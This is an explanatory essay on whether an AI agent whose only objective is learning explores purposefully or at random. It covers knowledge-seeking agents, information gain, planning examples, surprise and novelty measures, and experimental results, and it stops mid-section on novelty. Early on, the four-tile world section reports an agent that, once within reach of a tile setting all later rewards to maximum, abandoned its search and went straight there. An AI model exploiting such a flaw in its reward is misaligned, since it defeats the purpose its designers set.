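# Can an agent whose only objective is learning behave purposefully?

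## What would it mean for learning to be an agent's only objective?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a rat, a shopper, a chess program or a robot vacuum cleaner. Most theories give the agent something to obtain, such as food or points in a game, and treat learning as a way to obtain more of it. A pure learner is an agent whose only objective is to learn. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* develops a mathematical version, whose goal is "to entirely explore its world in an optimal way".

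One objection to taking such an agent seriously is that it would explore at random, because with nothing to aim at, it would have no reason to look in one place before another. Another is that nobody would build it, because an agent that pursues only knowledge is no use to whoever pays for it. These objections are independent, since a pure learner might behave in an orderly way and still find no buyer. The objection about builders needs evidence about builders, but to judge the one about random exploration, one first has to define learning, randomness and purpose. Random exploration is the intuitive expectation, at least at first. Changkun (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, gave an AI agent a clean computer and no goal, assumed that its choices would be random, and found that they were not. However, having no goal is a different condition from having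 learning as the goal.

### A four-tile world

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) ran several theoretical agents through a maze on a ten-by-ten grid, where one tile holds a dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.75. We can illustrate the standard terms with a small robot in a four-tile version of this maze.

An action is a move the agent can make, such as a step to the left. An observation is what the agent perceives in return, such as a wall. A reward is a number that comes with each observation, such as one point when the dispenser releases a reward and zero otherwise, and the agent tries to accumulate it. A policy is the rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. It may assign probabilities to actions, so "toss a coin at every junction" is a policy, as is "turn right at every wall". The horizon is the number of future steps the agent considers when it plans.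 In one of Aslanides's runs, the horizon was six. The agent searched for the dispenser until it came within six steps of a different tile, which set every later reward to the maximum, and then it went straight to that tile.

The other terms concern belief. A hypothesis is one complete account of how the surroundings respond to actions, for instance that the dispenser is on tile 3. The model class is the set of hypotheses the agent can entertain at all. Here it has four members, one per tile. A dispenser that changes tiles overnight is not among them, so no quantity of evidence will bring the robot round to that idea. The prior is the probability the agent gives each hypothesis before an observation (a quarter for each tile, say), and the posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

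posterior of h = (prior of h × probability of the observation if h is true) ÷ (the same product, summed over all hypotheses)

Suppose the robot steps onto tile 1 and nothing comes out. This happens one time in four if the dispenser is there, and every time if it is elsewhere. Multiplying each tile's prior probability of 1/4 by the matching likelihood gives 1/16 for tile 1 and 1/4 for each of the other three, for a sum of 13/16. Dividing by that sum lowers tile 1's probability from 1/4 to 1/13 and raises each of the others to 4/13.

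Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a probability distribution is. To calculate it, you multiply each probability by its base-two logarithm, add up the results and change the sign, which gives the formula H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely tiles have 2 bits. After the empty visit to tile 1, the robot's entropy is about 1.85 bits. A payout would have reduced it to zero, because tile 1 can only pay out if the dispenser is there.

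### Exploring for reward and exploring to learn

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, usually treats exploration as a means to reward. In the standard set-up, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, the agent starts with no knowledge of the task, has to try the available actions to find those that yield high reward, and then exploits them. The philosopher Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, describes the simplest way to do this, the ε-greedy policy, in which the agent takes a random action some small percentage of the time and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. Each random action looks irrational on its own, but without any exploration the agent can settle for the first decent option and never find the better one. This policy is probably a good part of the reason people tend to think that explorers act at random.

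But the randomness is a substitute for planning that takes less computation, and an agent that plans can do without it. The blog post *emergent exploration* gives a small example. An agent starts at A and on each step can stay where it is or move between A and B. Any action at A earns 0. The agent believes that actions at B are equally likely to earn 1 every time or lose 1 every time. If it never leaves A, it earns nothing. If it goes to B and finds that actions there lose points, it loses one or two and returns to A for good. If they earn points, it stays and earns one on every remaining step. With twenty steps left, the trip is worth making, so an agent that maximises expected reward goes to B without taking any random actions. With two steps left, the trip earns nothing on average, so the same agent has no reason to find out what B earns.

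That agent still explores for the sake of reward. Nagel, by contrast, gives an animal example from the 1920s of learning as an end. Rats that had gone 24 hours without food returned to cages with food in plain view and fresh bedding on the floor, and they explored the bedding before they ate. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) defines "autonomous exploration" similarly for software. The agent receives no task, only a fixed number of interactions, which it uses to find out how the environment works, including the layout of a map, the arguments a tool accepts, and any unstated constraints. It then writes a summary of what happened.

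Most reinforcement learning agents learn because knowledge helps them with something else. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, disputes an argument that overlooks such agents by assuming that a mind either has an emotional drive to enjoy finding things out or has no interest in learning at all. Once a reward-seeker knows the useful facts, it behaves differently from an agent whose only objective is learning. A reward-seeker that has found the dispenser stays on the dispenser's tile, while a pure learner whose model class allows for something unknown on every tile has no reason to stay once it knows how the dispenser works.

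### What counts as learning

An agent learns, in one sense, when its beliefs come closer to the truth. Nagel holds that a person can know only what is true, though they can believe falsehoods. An agent can therefore become less uncertain without learning in this sense. Suppose the dispenser really was on tile 1 and the robot had bad luck that occurs one time in four. The entropy of its beliefs fell from 2 bits to 1.85, but its confidence in the true hypothesis also fell, from 1/4 to 1/13. Averaged over the four places where the dispenser might be, a visit moves the robot's beliefs towards the truth, although on a single run it may move them away.

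An agent can also learn in the sense of predicting better, which doesn't require the right account of the world. Someone with a year of tide tables for one harbour can predict high water well, whatever they believe about the Moon. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), builds a theory of curiosity on this sense of learning, in which data are interesting to an observer as long as the observer is getting better at predicting or compressing them. Nagel retells Schmidhuber's example of a vision system in front of a screen of white noise. The screen is rich in information in the engineer's sense, because nobody can compress the signal. But the system never gets better at predicting it, so on Schmidhuber's theory the screen is dull. A dark room is dull too, because after one glance the system can't get any better at predicting it.

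*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses the example of a machine with an alarm to separate surprise from evidence. The alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and leaves the display dark afterwards. Playing keeps the display producing digits and colours. The agent already knows the probabilistic rule that the display follows. It still can't predict the individual outputs, but they give it no evidence about anything it has left to learn. Randomness that no amount of learning can make predictable is called noise.

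Finally, learning can mean acquiring a skill. Nagel cites Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys, which worked at a mechanical puzzle with six catches, clasps and levers until they could open it reliably. Their learning curves looked like those of hungry or thirsty animals working for food or water. An agent that seeks skill can behave differently from one that seeks knowledge. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compared simulated agents that ran on rewards computed from their own experience. Some were rewarded for information gain, roughly how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs, and others for empowerment, the amount of influence their actions have over what they will observe next. In one simulation, the agent driven by empowerment alone explored the corner room where it started but never got through the narrow exit, while agents with other motives did. So we can't predict what an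 agent will do from the fact that its only objective is to learn, unless we also know which kind of learning is meant.

### Random actions and arbitrary subjects

Random exploration means choosing actions by chance, without regard to what the agent is likely to learn from them. For example, a man in a waiting room might press buttons on the television remote while looking out of the window. He will learn a little about whatever is on, but he doesn't choose each button based on what he would find out by pressing it.

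A person can choose a subject arbitrarily and still pursue it methodically. Suppose a woman decides to record every manhole cover in her town. Manhole covers are no better a subject than door knockers or lichens, and she may have drawn the subject out of a hat. But she works from a street map, covers one district each weekend, and notes each cover's foundry and date. If a parked van blocks her view, she comes back on Sunday.

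"Random" can describe how an agent chooses its subject or how it chooses its actions, and the claim that a pure learner would explore at random seems plausible largely because people confuse the two. If a pure learner has no basis for preferring one subject to another, it follows at most that its subject will be arbitrary; its actions need not be arbitrary once it has a subject. Anyone who denies that even the subject would be arbitrary has to find something in the idea of learning, or in the agent's starting beliefs, that favours one subject over another. Evidence that curious agents act in an orderly way does not settle that separate dispute.

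Randomness in an agent's behavior proves little about whether it is acting purposefully. A pollster, for example, draws names at random because a random sample will teach her more about the electorate than a survey of her neighbors would.

In some cases, it is hard to tell by watching whether behaviour is purposeful. Sensorimotor AI's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a baby crawling around a room, touching things and putting them in its mouth, with no task and no supervisor, and calls this behaviour "structured, purposeful, and unmistakably intelligent". That may well be right, but an observer could equally think the baby is like the man with the remote, and the description alone does not show which view is correct.

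### A test of purpose

Rohin Shah, who writes on AI safety, offers a test for purposeful behaviour in his essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. He compares two hypothetical programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches through the possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. They play identically until the rules are reversed, so that three in a row loses. The searching program plays the new game perfectly, while the one with the table keeps making its old moves and loses to almost anybody. For Shah, the difference is that an observer can predict what the searching program will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve its goal, so purposeful behaviour is behaviour that can be predicted in this way from a stated goal.

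A reader objected that whoever wrote the table must have aimed at winning. Shah agreed, but said the aim need not be inside the system. Likewise, a pure learner's orderly behaviour may reflect its designer's purposes rather than its own. We can distinguish the two only by seeing how the learner responds to a change the designer did not provide for.

The test does not require the objective to be a state of the outside world. Neither does the definition in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021), which replies to Shah on the related question of whether consistent preferences push AI systems towards having goals. Grace defines goal-directedness as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and an accurate posterior can be one of those outcomes.

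Suppose a robot has to learn the colours of eight balls in eight closed rooms. Each ball is red or blue with even odds, so the robot's uncertainty about the colours has an entropy of 8 bits. A note one step behind the robot gives the colour of one ball, and a chart five steps ahead, down a corridor, gives all eight. The robot has six steps left, too few to reach both. If its objective is to learn the colours and its planning horizon is long enough, it should ignore the note and walk to the chart. A robot that chooses between forward and back by tossing a coin at every step would reach the chart only one time in 32. If the corridor is blocked but a side passage leads to the chart in six steps, the robot trying to learn the colours should take the passage. If the passage takes seven steps, it should go back and read the note.

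An observer can look for two signs of purpose in the example. The first is that the agent gives up a small gain now for a larger one later. Nagel expects this of any agent for which surprise works as reward, because reinforcement learning will teach it to pass up small surprises, such as coin flips, for actions that may lead to bigger ones. The second is that the agent changes course when its route is blocked, in a way that serves its objective. Neither sign proves that the agent has a purpose, because a lookup table with the right entries would produce both in any maze that its author had foreseen. The observer therefore has to test the agent in new circumstances.

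The test counts in favour of purpose when the goal yields precise predictions that come true. Shah points out that people sometimes explain a system by a goal only because they know too little about it to do better, so the explanation reflects their ignorance.

Shah acknowledges a gap in the test. If anything can count as a goal, every agent passes, because its goal could always be to follow the exact policy it follows. The man with the remote, for example, would have the goal of pressing those buttons in that order. Shah wants to count "human well-being" as a goal and exclude both "the particular policy" and "pick actions that start with the letter A", but he does not know of a theoretical principle that separates them. A commenter suggested that the goal must not depend on how the actions are labeled. This excludes the goal about the letter A, but it is less clear that it excludes the particular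 policy.

"Learn the colours of the eight balls" is a reasonable candidate on any of these views. It is short, names no actions, and predicts behaviour in mazes that nobody has built. "Learn" alone is a much weaker candidate, because almost any behaviour teaches an agent something. Anyone applying the test to a pure learner therefore has to write down the objective, including the measure of learning and the agent's starting beliefs, before looking at what the agent does.

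## Why does an agent that plans to learn not act at random?

Orseau defined such an objective in 2011, for an agent that falls between two older theoretical models. Solomonoff induction predicts a stream of data by weighing every computable explanation of it, but takes no actions. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's reward-seeking agent, uses the same kind of prediction to choose what to do. Orseau objected that some "teacher" has to define AIXI's rewards, whereas his knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher.

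An agent that plans to learn takes the action with the highest expected score, just as a reward-seeking planner does. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, programmed both kinds. Their knowledge-seeking agents differ from their Bayesian reward-seeker only in the utility function, the formula that scores a history of actions and observations. Both kinds use the same hypotheses, Bayes' rule and search through possible futures. Changing the formula doesn't in itself make the planner's choices random, so a pure learner of this kind would act randomly only if the formula gave its actions the same expected score. Whether that happens depends on the formula.

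### Information gain

Orseau's agents of 2011 scored an observation by how improbable they had thought it, which works in a deterministic world but makes noise attractive. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, defined a version for worlds that contain chance. Its score is the information gain, the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs:

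information gain = H(beliefs before the observation) − H(beliefs after it)

The agent can't know this number until it has made the observation, so it plans with the expected value. Write w(ν) for the probability it currently gives to hypothesis ν, ν(e) for the probability of observation e if ν is true, and ξ(e) for the agent's overall prediction, which is the average of all the ν(e) weighted by w(ν). Then

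expected information gain = Σ w(ν) × KL(ν‖ξ), summed over all hypotheses ν

KL(ν‖ξ) = Σ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) ÷ ξ(e)], summed over all observations e

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average number of bits a forecaster loses by predicting with ξ when ν is true. An action therefore scores well when the hypotheses the agent considers plausible make predictions that differ from the average prediction. If they all assign the same probabilities to its outcomes, the action scores zero.

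*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states this identity and credits it to Tor Lattimore. The derivation needs only Bayes' rule. The expected fall in entropy is Σ w(ν) ν(e) log₂ [w(ν|e) ÷ w(ν)], summed over hypotheses ν and observations e, where w(ν|e) is the posterior. By Bayes' rule, w(ν|e) = w(ν) ν(e) ÷ ξ(e), so the ratio inside the logarithm equals ν(e) ÷ ξ(e). Substituting that ratio and grouping the terms by hypothesis gives the weighted divergence above.

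The robot on four tiles can serve as a check that the two ways of calculating expected gain agree. The robot starts with 2 bits of entropy. A visit to tile 1 has a 3/16 chance of a payout, which would leave no uncertainty, and a 13/16 chance of coming up empty, which would leave 1.85 bits. On average 1.51 bits remain, so the expected gain is 0.49 bits. The second calculation uses the divergence between the true chances and the robot's predictions. If the dispenser is on tile 1, the true chance of a payout is 3/4 and the robot's prediction is 3/16, so the divergence is 1.07 bits. If the dispenser is elsewhere, the visit is certain to come up empty and the robot's prediction of that is 13/16, so the divergence is 0.30 bits. Weighting these divergences by 1/4 and 3/4, the probabilities of the two cases, also gives 0.49 bits.

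After one empty visit to tile 1, the tiles no longer offer equal expected information gain. A second try on tile 1 has an expected gain of about 0.26 bits, compared with about 0.53 for any of the other three. If all four are equally easy to reach, the robot should try a new tile. A robot that chose at random would return to tile 1 on its next move a quarter of the time.

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) expresses the same objective as the mutual information between the agent's future observations and the unknown parameters of its environment. This is how much the observations would, on average, reduce the agent's uncertainty about the parameters. Flips of a coin that the agent already knows is fair have no mutual information with any parameter, so the agent has no interest in them.

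### Looking several steps ahead

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, showed how to turn a score for single actions into a plan. They measure the gain from an observation as the divergence of the posterior from the prior, which has the same expected value as the fall in entropy, though the two can differ for a single observation. Suppose a robot is 90 per cent sure which of two tiles has the dispenser. If it visits that tile and gets no payout, its entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.89 bits, whereas the divergence is never negative.

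Planning is possible because gains add up in expectation. The expected gain from two observations is the expected gain from the first plus the expected gain from the second once the first is known. Actual gains don't add up this way. Sun and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from a distribution with three outcomes and let a learner estimate the probabilities. The running sum of its one-step gains climbed steadily, but the distance between its current and starting beliefs went up and down, because some observations moved those beliefs back towards where they started. This doesn't interfere with planning, because the planner uses expected gains.

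So the agent can work backwards from its last step, as a reward-seeker would:

value of action a with τ steps left = expected gain from a + expected value of the best action with τ − 1 steps left

With one step left, the second term disappears and the agent takes the action with the largest expected immediate gain. With more steps left, the best action may be one that teaches the agent nothing but leads to a state where it can learn. Sun and colleagues prove that this procedure achieves the largest expected gain of any policy over the given number of steps, including policies that assign probabilities to actions. A random explorer with the same beliefs and number of steps therefore can't expect to learn more than the planner, and it can match the planner only if it never chooses an action that is worse than the best one available.

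### Two levers and a corridor

We can calculate exactly how much a random explorer loses in the following world. The agent has three actions. Lever A flips a coin that the agent knows to be fair. Lever B always shows the same digit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The third action is a step along a corridor, and four steps in a row reveal a fixed symbol, which is equally likely to be any of eight. Pulling either lever returns the agent to the start of the corridor. The two possible digits and eight possible symbols give sixteen equally likely hypotheses, so the agent begins with 4 bits of entropy.

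Pulling lever A never has an expected information gain, because heads has the same probability under every hypothesis. The first pull of lever B has an expected gain of 1 bit, and later pulls have none. The last step in the corridor has an expected gain of 3 bits, and the three steps before it have none in themselves.

If the agent has four steps, we can find the value of each action by working backwards. At the end of the corridor with one step left, the best action is worth 3 bits, so each step down the corridor is also worth 3 bits. Pulling lever B at the start gains 1 bit but leaves only three steps, too few to collect the 3 bits at the end of the corridor. Pulling lever A at the start teaches the agent nothing, but it is also worth 1 bit because the agent can still pull lever B afterwards. The agent therefore walks down the corridor and pulls neither lever.

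A one-step maximiser considers only immediate gain, so it first pulls lever B, the only action that offers any, and ends with 1 bit. Choosing uniformly at random among the three actions does worse than either planning or one-step maximising. A random agent pulls lever B at least once with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴ = 65/81, and takes four corridor steps in a row with probability 1/81. Its expected gain is 65/81 + 3 × 1/81 = 68/81 of a bit, or about 0.84.

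With five steps the planner has time for everything.

| | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| One-step maximiser | 1 bit | about 1.11 bits |
| Uniformly random choice | about 0.84 bits | about 0.93 bits |

The extra ninth of a bit in the middle row depends on luck. After pulling lever B, the one-step maximiser expects no gain from any next action. If it then picks at random, it has a 1 in 27 chance of taking three corridor steps in a row, which brings the symbol into view.

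The random agent takes 120 actions on average to see the symbol, while the planner needs four. If no mistake is irreversible, both finish with the same knowledge. The gap grows very quickly with the length of the corridor. In a corridor of ten steps, the random agent needs 88,572 actions on average.

In theory, the planner also passes Shah's test of purpose. If somebody replaces the eight symbols with one symbol the agent already knows, the corridor loses its value and the agent should pull lever B instead.

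### What the agent is sure to learn

The example has sixteen hypotheses and a clear end, but Orseau and colleagues define their agent for any countable class of hypotheses (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and any prior over it. They are most interested in the class of all computable environments, including those that involve chance, with a prior modelled on Solomonoff's. As with the dispenser that moves overnight, the agent can learn the truth only if the true hypothesis is in the class and has a prior probability above zero.

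Their main result is that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. A Bayesian agent is not guaranteed to do this in general. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that if the true environment is in the class, a Bayesian agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the right value, whatever the policy is. But the agent can still be badly wrong about everything else. If it thinks a better policy is worse, it may never try that policy and so never find out, like the traveller with two steps left who had no reason to see what B earned.

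A knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, looks for disagreement among its hypotheses. If two hypotheses that each still hold a fair share of its belief predict different results for an action, that action has a positive expected gain, and the agent has a reason to take it if nothing better is in reach. Roughly, it can ignore an action for good only when the hypotheses it still takes seriously agree about what the action would do, or when the disagreement lies beyond its horizon. It also doesn't need to try every action. For example, the four-tile robot can infer from a payout on tile 3 what would happen on tile 1.

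Orseau proved that his original agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the value of its policy, measured by the agent's own standard, converges to the best achievable value over time. His proof covers a certain class of horizon functions, which are rules for how far ahead the agent looks at each point in its life. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), agents that seek entropy and agents that seek information gain are both strongly asymptotically optimal if the environment is deterministic and computable. The result about untaken actions also holds in stochastic environments, but only for agents that seek information gain.

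For reward-seekers, however, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in general. A weaker version, in which the shortfall vanishes only on average over time, is possible for some ways of discounting the future and impossible for others. The two kinds of agent have different measures of success, so this doesn't make one better than the other, but it does show that dropping reward removes a difficulty. A pure learner never has to decide, as a reward-seeker does at every step, whether one more experiment is worth the reward it gives up.

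To make reward-seeking agents explore more, Lattimore proposes a hybrid called BayesExp. Whenever the expected information gain from the best available investigation exceeds a threshold, the hybrid stops seeking reward and follows the knowledge-seeking policy for a period. Otherwise it seeks reward. The threshold shrinks towards zero over the agent's life. BayesExp therefore explores in planned bursts, whereas an ε-greedy policy explores by taking random actions.

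An optimal policy exists when the horizon is finite and there are finitely many actions and observations. With an infinite horizon, the total expected gain can be infinite, and then the agent can't use it to rank policies. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where the expected gain from T flips grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of T. Discounting later gains usually solves the problem, as does a prior with finite entropy. Discounting can still fail in a world with an endless supply of ever larger slot machines, if they open so quickly that the gains grow faster than the discount shrinks them.

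Sun and colleagues also prove that, in one family of worlds, an agent that treats its current beliefs as fixed while it plans will, with probability 1, try every action in every state infinitely often. This simplification makes the planning computationally manageable. The worlds have a finite number of states, the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The amount the agent expects to learn from an action in a given state falls roughly as one over the number of times it has tried that action there, so eventually it expects to learn more by going to another state to try an action it has neglected.

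### Planned against random exploration

These theorems are mostly about the long run. An agent could satisfy them and still take longer to learn than anybody would wait, so it matters how planned exploration performs over a few hundred steps.

*Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (Little and Sommer, 2011) studies this in simulated worlds. The learner moves from state to state and estimates, for each action in each state, the probabilities of where it will end up. Its score is "missing information", the divergence between the true probabilities and its estimates, added up over every state and action. Only the experimenters, who know the true probabilities, can calculate this number, so the learner chooses actions by using its own estimates to predict how much each action will reduce it.

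There are three kinds of world. A Dense World has ten states and four actions, and any action can lead to any state. A Maze has 36 rooms in a six-by-six grid, four unreliable moves, and 30 transporters in the walls that all lead to the same base room. A 1-2-3 World has 20 states and three actions. The first action has one possible target, the second has two and the third has three. One state is among these targets 25, 44 and 58 per cent of the time respectively.

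Little and Sommer found that an agent has to coordinate its actions over time to learn efficiently when its position tightly limits what it can observe next. Their exploration policy learned more efficiently than earlier approaches across the different worlds, and the better models it produced then helped with navigation and collecting rewards. The designs of these worlds suggest why coordination should matter more in some than in others. In a Dense World, even an agent that acts at random gets moved to many different places. In a Maze, the far rooms are several correct moves away, and a wrong move may send the agent back to the base, much as pulling a lever does to the agent in the corridor. How much acting at random slows learning therefore depends on how much of what there is to learn can be reached only through a sequence of correct moves.

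*Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2019) presents a method, MAX, that works out where it expects to learn and then plans a route there before it has seen anything in that place. MAX can't keep a probability for every possible world, so it trains several models on different parts of its experience and looks for actions whose results the models predict differently. It measures this disagreement as the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. With a full set of hypotheses instead of a few models, this is the expected information gain again.

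The experimenters tested MAX on a chain of 50 states. The agent starts one state from the left end, and each episode lasts 59 steps. The experimenters swapped the effects of the two actions in about half the states so that the agent couldn't reach the right end by repeating one action. Getting there takes 48 moves to the right, which leaves room for very few in the wrong direction, so a random explorer's chance of reaching the end falls exponentially as the chain gets longer. MAX had tried all the transitions in the chain after about 15 episodes. It acted at random in the first three to collect data to learn from. Two established methods had tried 40 per cent of the transitions after 60 episodes.

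The 40 per cent figure is for two baselines that do better than acting at random. Both react to novelty only after finding it by chance, so the comparison shows the advantage of planning to find it. Some of the gap may instead arise because the baselines are also trying to earn reward.

Shyam and colleagues included a purely random explorer in their tests with two simulated bodies, and added a little noise to the motion of each. In a U-shaped maze, a four-legged "ant" controlled by MAX reached the far end within 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps, when the reactive methods were only about halfway. With the other body, a two-legged "half cheetah", each explorer first gathered data without a task, and the experimenters then used its data to teach the half cheetah to run and to flip. The methods that planned their exploration were quicker and better overall than those that reacted. The random explorer's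 results suggested that flipping was harder to prepare for than running, which fits the idea that random movement does least badly where useful experience is easy to get.

Aslanides tested the theory's own knowledge-seeking agent in a maze, the ten-by-ten grid with one dispenser. In the agent's model, each tile could be empty, a wall or a dispenser, independently of the others. The agent received four signals showing which neighbouring tiles were walls. By step 14 it was heading deep into the maze. It first stepped on the dispenser at step 72, then moved on to tiles it hadn't yet visited. By step 200 it had long since visited every reachable tile but was still exploring, because a tile that dispenses nothing on one visit may still be a dispenser.

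The random explorer in the same thesis sought reward, so Aslanides didn't compare it with the knowledge-seeking agent. He compared it with an agent that used Thompson sampling. This agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, acts for a while as though the hypothesis were true, and then draws again. It chooses its goal at random but pursues it purposefully. This wasted time in the maze, where the agent never found the dispenser before step 50 in 50 runs and took much longer to get going than the agent that weighed all its hypotheses together. It still clearly beat the random explorer, which occasionally took random actions. But the random explorer also had no model of the maze, so its random actions weren't the only reason it did worse.

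### Ties and the cost of planning

The planner can still have several equally good plans. In the five-step version of the example, it can pull lever B and then walk the corridor, or do these in the reverse order. Both orders give 4 bits, so the theory doesn't determine which one the agent will choose. A designer has to add a rule such as "take the first in the list" or "toss a coin".

When subjects tie in this way, a pure learner's choice between them can be arbitrary. If we add a second corridor to the example, identical to the first but with its own eight symbols, and give the agent four steps, each corridor is worth 3 bits at the start and the agent has no reason to prefer either. After one step into the left-hand corridor, going on is worth 3 bits, while turning back leaves time only for lever B. The agent therefore chooses a corridor at random but has a reason for every step after that.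 How many subjects are tied like this depends on the learner's prior.

Ties can also lead an agent to put things off. Suppose it always looks exactly five steps ahead and has already pulled lever B. It can then gain 3 bits within those five steps either by walking the corridor now or by pulling lever A first and walking the corridor afterwards. If it always breaks this tie in favour of lever A, it will face the same choice at every step and never see the symbol. Discounting later gains even slightly prevents this, because it makes the earlier walk worth more, and so does giving the agent's life a fixed end.

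Once the agent knows both the digit and the symbol, it has nothing left to learn. All three actions then have a value of zero at every horizon, so it may pull lever A forever, toss coins, or walk up and down. The objection that a pure learner would act at random is correct about this agent, but its actions are no longer exploration. The same happens earlier if the agent can't reach what it has left to learn, for instance when it knows the digit but has only three steps left, too few to learn the symbol.

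The other limit is the amount of computation needed to work out the plan. Even in a finite world, the exact calculation by Sun and colleagues has to consider every sequence of actions and observations up to the horizon. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, looking ten steps ahead means considering about 10²⁰ sequences. For the universal version of the agent, which considers all computable environments, no program can calculate the predictions exactly. A program can only get closer to them, with no way to determine how close it is. Leike and Hutter show that when the horizon is finite, policies as close to optimal as one likes are "limit computable", meaning that a program exists whose answers eventually settle on the right one, although nobody running it can tell when they have settled. They could not prove this for exactly optimal policies, and they doubt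 that anyone will.

Working programs therefore rely on approximations. A six-by-six grid with two types of tile has about 7 × 10¹⁰ possible layouts, more than Aslanides and colleagues could hold in memory, so they restricted what their agents could be uncertain about. They also had the agents judge each plan from a sample of simulated futures. When Aslanides made that sample very small, even a reward-seeking agent that already knew the whole maze, including the dispenser's location, never reached the dispenser. A pure learner with too little computation could fail in the same way, and an observer might mistake its poor planning for a lack of purpose.

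## Which ways of measuring learning lead an agent astray?

An agent that plans for information gain ignores a fair coin only because of the formula that scores its observations. With a poor measure of learning, it can plan just as carefully and still learn nothing.

### Surprise

The simplest measure is surprise, which depends on how improbable an observation was according to the agent's own prediction ξ:

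surprise = −log₂ ξ(e)

An observation that the agent gave a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one that it gave 1/8 scores 3 bits. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that the surprise an agent should expect is the sum of two quantities:

expected surprise = expected information gain + noise

In the notation used earlier for information gain, this is

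−Σ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ) + Σ w(ν) H(ν)

Here H(ν) is the entropy of the observation if hypothesis ν is true, so the last term is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was right. The proof uses the fact that, for any hypothesis ν, log₂ [1 ÷ ξ(e)] equals log₂ [ν(e) ÷ ξ(e)] plus log₂ [1 ÷ ν(e)]. Averaging over observations and hypotheses turns the first part into the divergence and the second into the noise.

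Before its first visit to tile 1, the robot on four tiles expects a payout with probability 3/16, and the entropy of that prediction is 0.696 bits. Of this, 0.493 bits are information about where the dispenser is. The other 0.203 bits are noise, because even a robot that knew the dispenser was on tile 1 couldn't predict whether it would pay out this time.

Given the choice between the two levers and the corridor, an agent rewarded for surprise never enters the corridor, however far ahead it plans. Each pull of lever A flips a fair coin, which has an expected surprise of 1 bit but teaches the agent nothing. Four pulls yield 4 bits, while the corridor's four steps yield only 3. The agent may pull lever B once, since the first pull is also worth 1 bit, but otherwise it pulls lever A for ever.

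This agent is purposeful. If somebody swaps in a two-headed coin and the agent knows it, lever A loses its value, and an agent with four steps left should walk down the corridor. An observer who knows that the objective is surprise can predict this, so the agent passes Shah's test. Even with the original coin, the agent would have walked down the corridor if there had been 32 possible symbols at the end, since that is 5 bits for four steps. A surprise-seeker therefore learns when learning offers more bits per step than the best available source of noise, and afterwards returns to the noise, which never runs out.

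Programs that work with camera images often replace surprise with prediction error, typically the squared difference between the predicted image and the one received. If the agent watches a television that shows random images, this error never falls to zero. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a television that is already on somewhere in the environment from one that the agent can switch on itself with a remote control.

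A designer might reward an agent for accurate predictions, believing that they are a sign of learning. The agent can then do no better than to walk into a dark room where everything is predictable and stay there. An agent with the opposite objective, seeking surprise, would leave the room as soon as it expected something less predictable elsewhere.

If nothing in the world is random, the noise term is zero and expected surprise equals expected information gain. But a surprise-seeker can fail even there if its model class is too small. Suppose a screen shows the digits of π in order, and the agent can entertain only hypotheses in which each digit is drawn independently with fixed probabilities. It will settle on a probability of about one tenth for each digit and be surprised by 3.3 bits every time, forever. If its model class also contained the rule for π, with a prior probability of one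 in a thousand, its total surprise could never exceed log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. An agent that seeks information gain with the same small model class would do a little better, because it would leave after learning how often each digit occurs, but it would never discover π.

### Novelty

Novelty depends on how rarely the agent has been in a state. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, compared several models of how people explore. Their novelty-seeking model uses this formula:

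novelty of s = −log f(s)

f(s) = (1 + visits to s) ÷ (1 + number of known states + all visits so far)

The model of Modirshanechi and colleagues also accounts for forgetting by letting old visits fade from the count. Without forgetting, an agent that has spent 99 steps in a dark room and knows no other state assigns the room a novelty of 0.014 bits. It assigns 6.7 bits to a state it has never seen, so it has a strong reason to leave.

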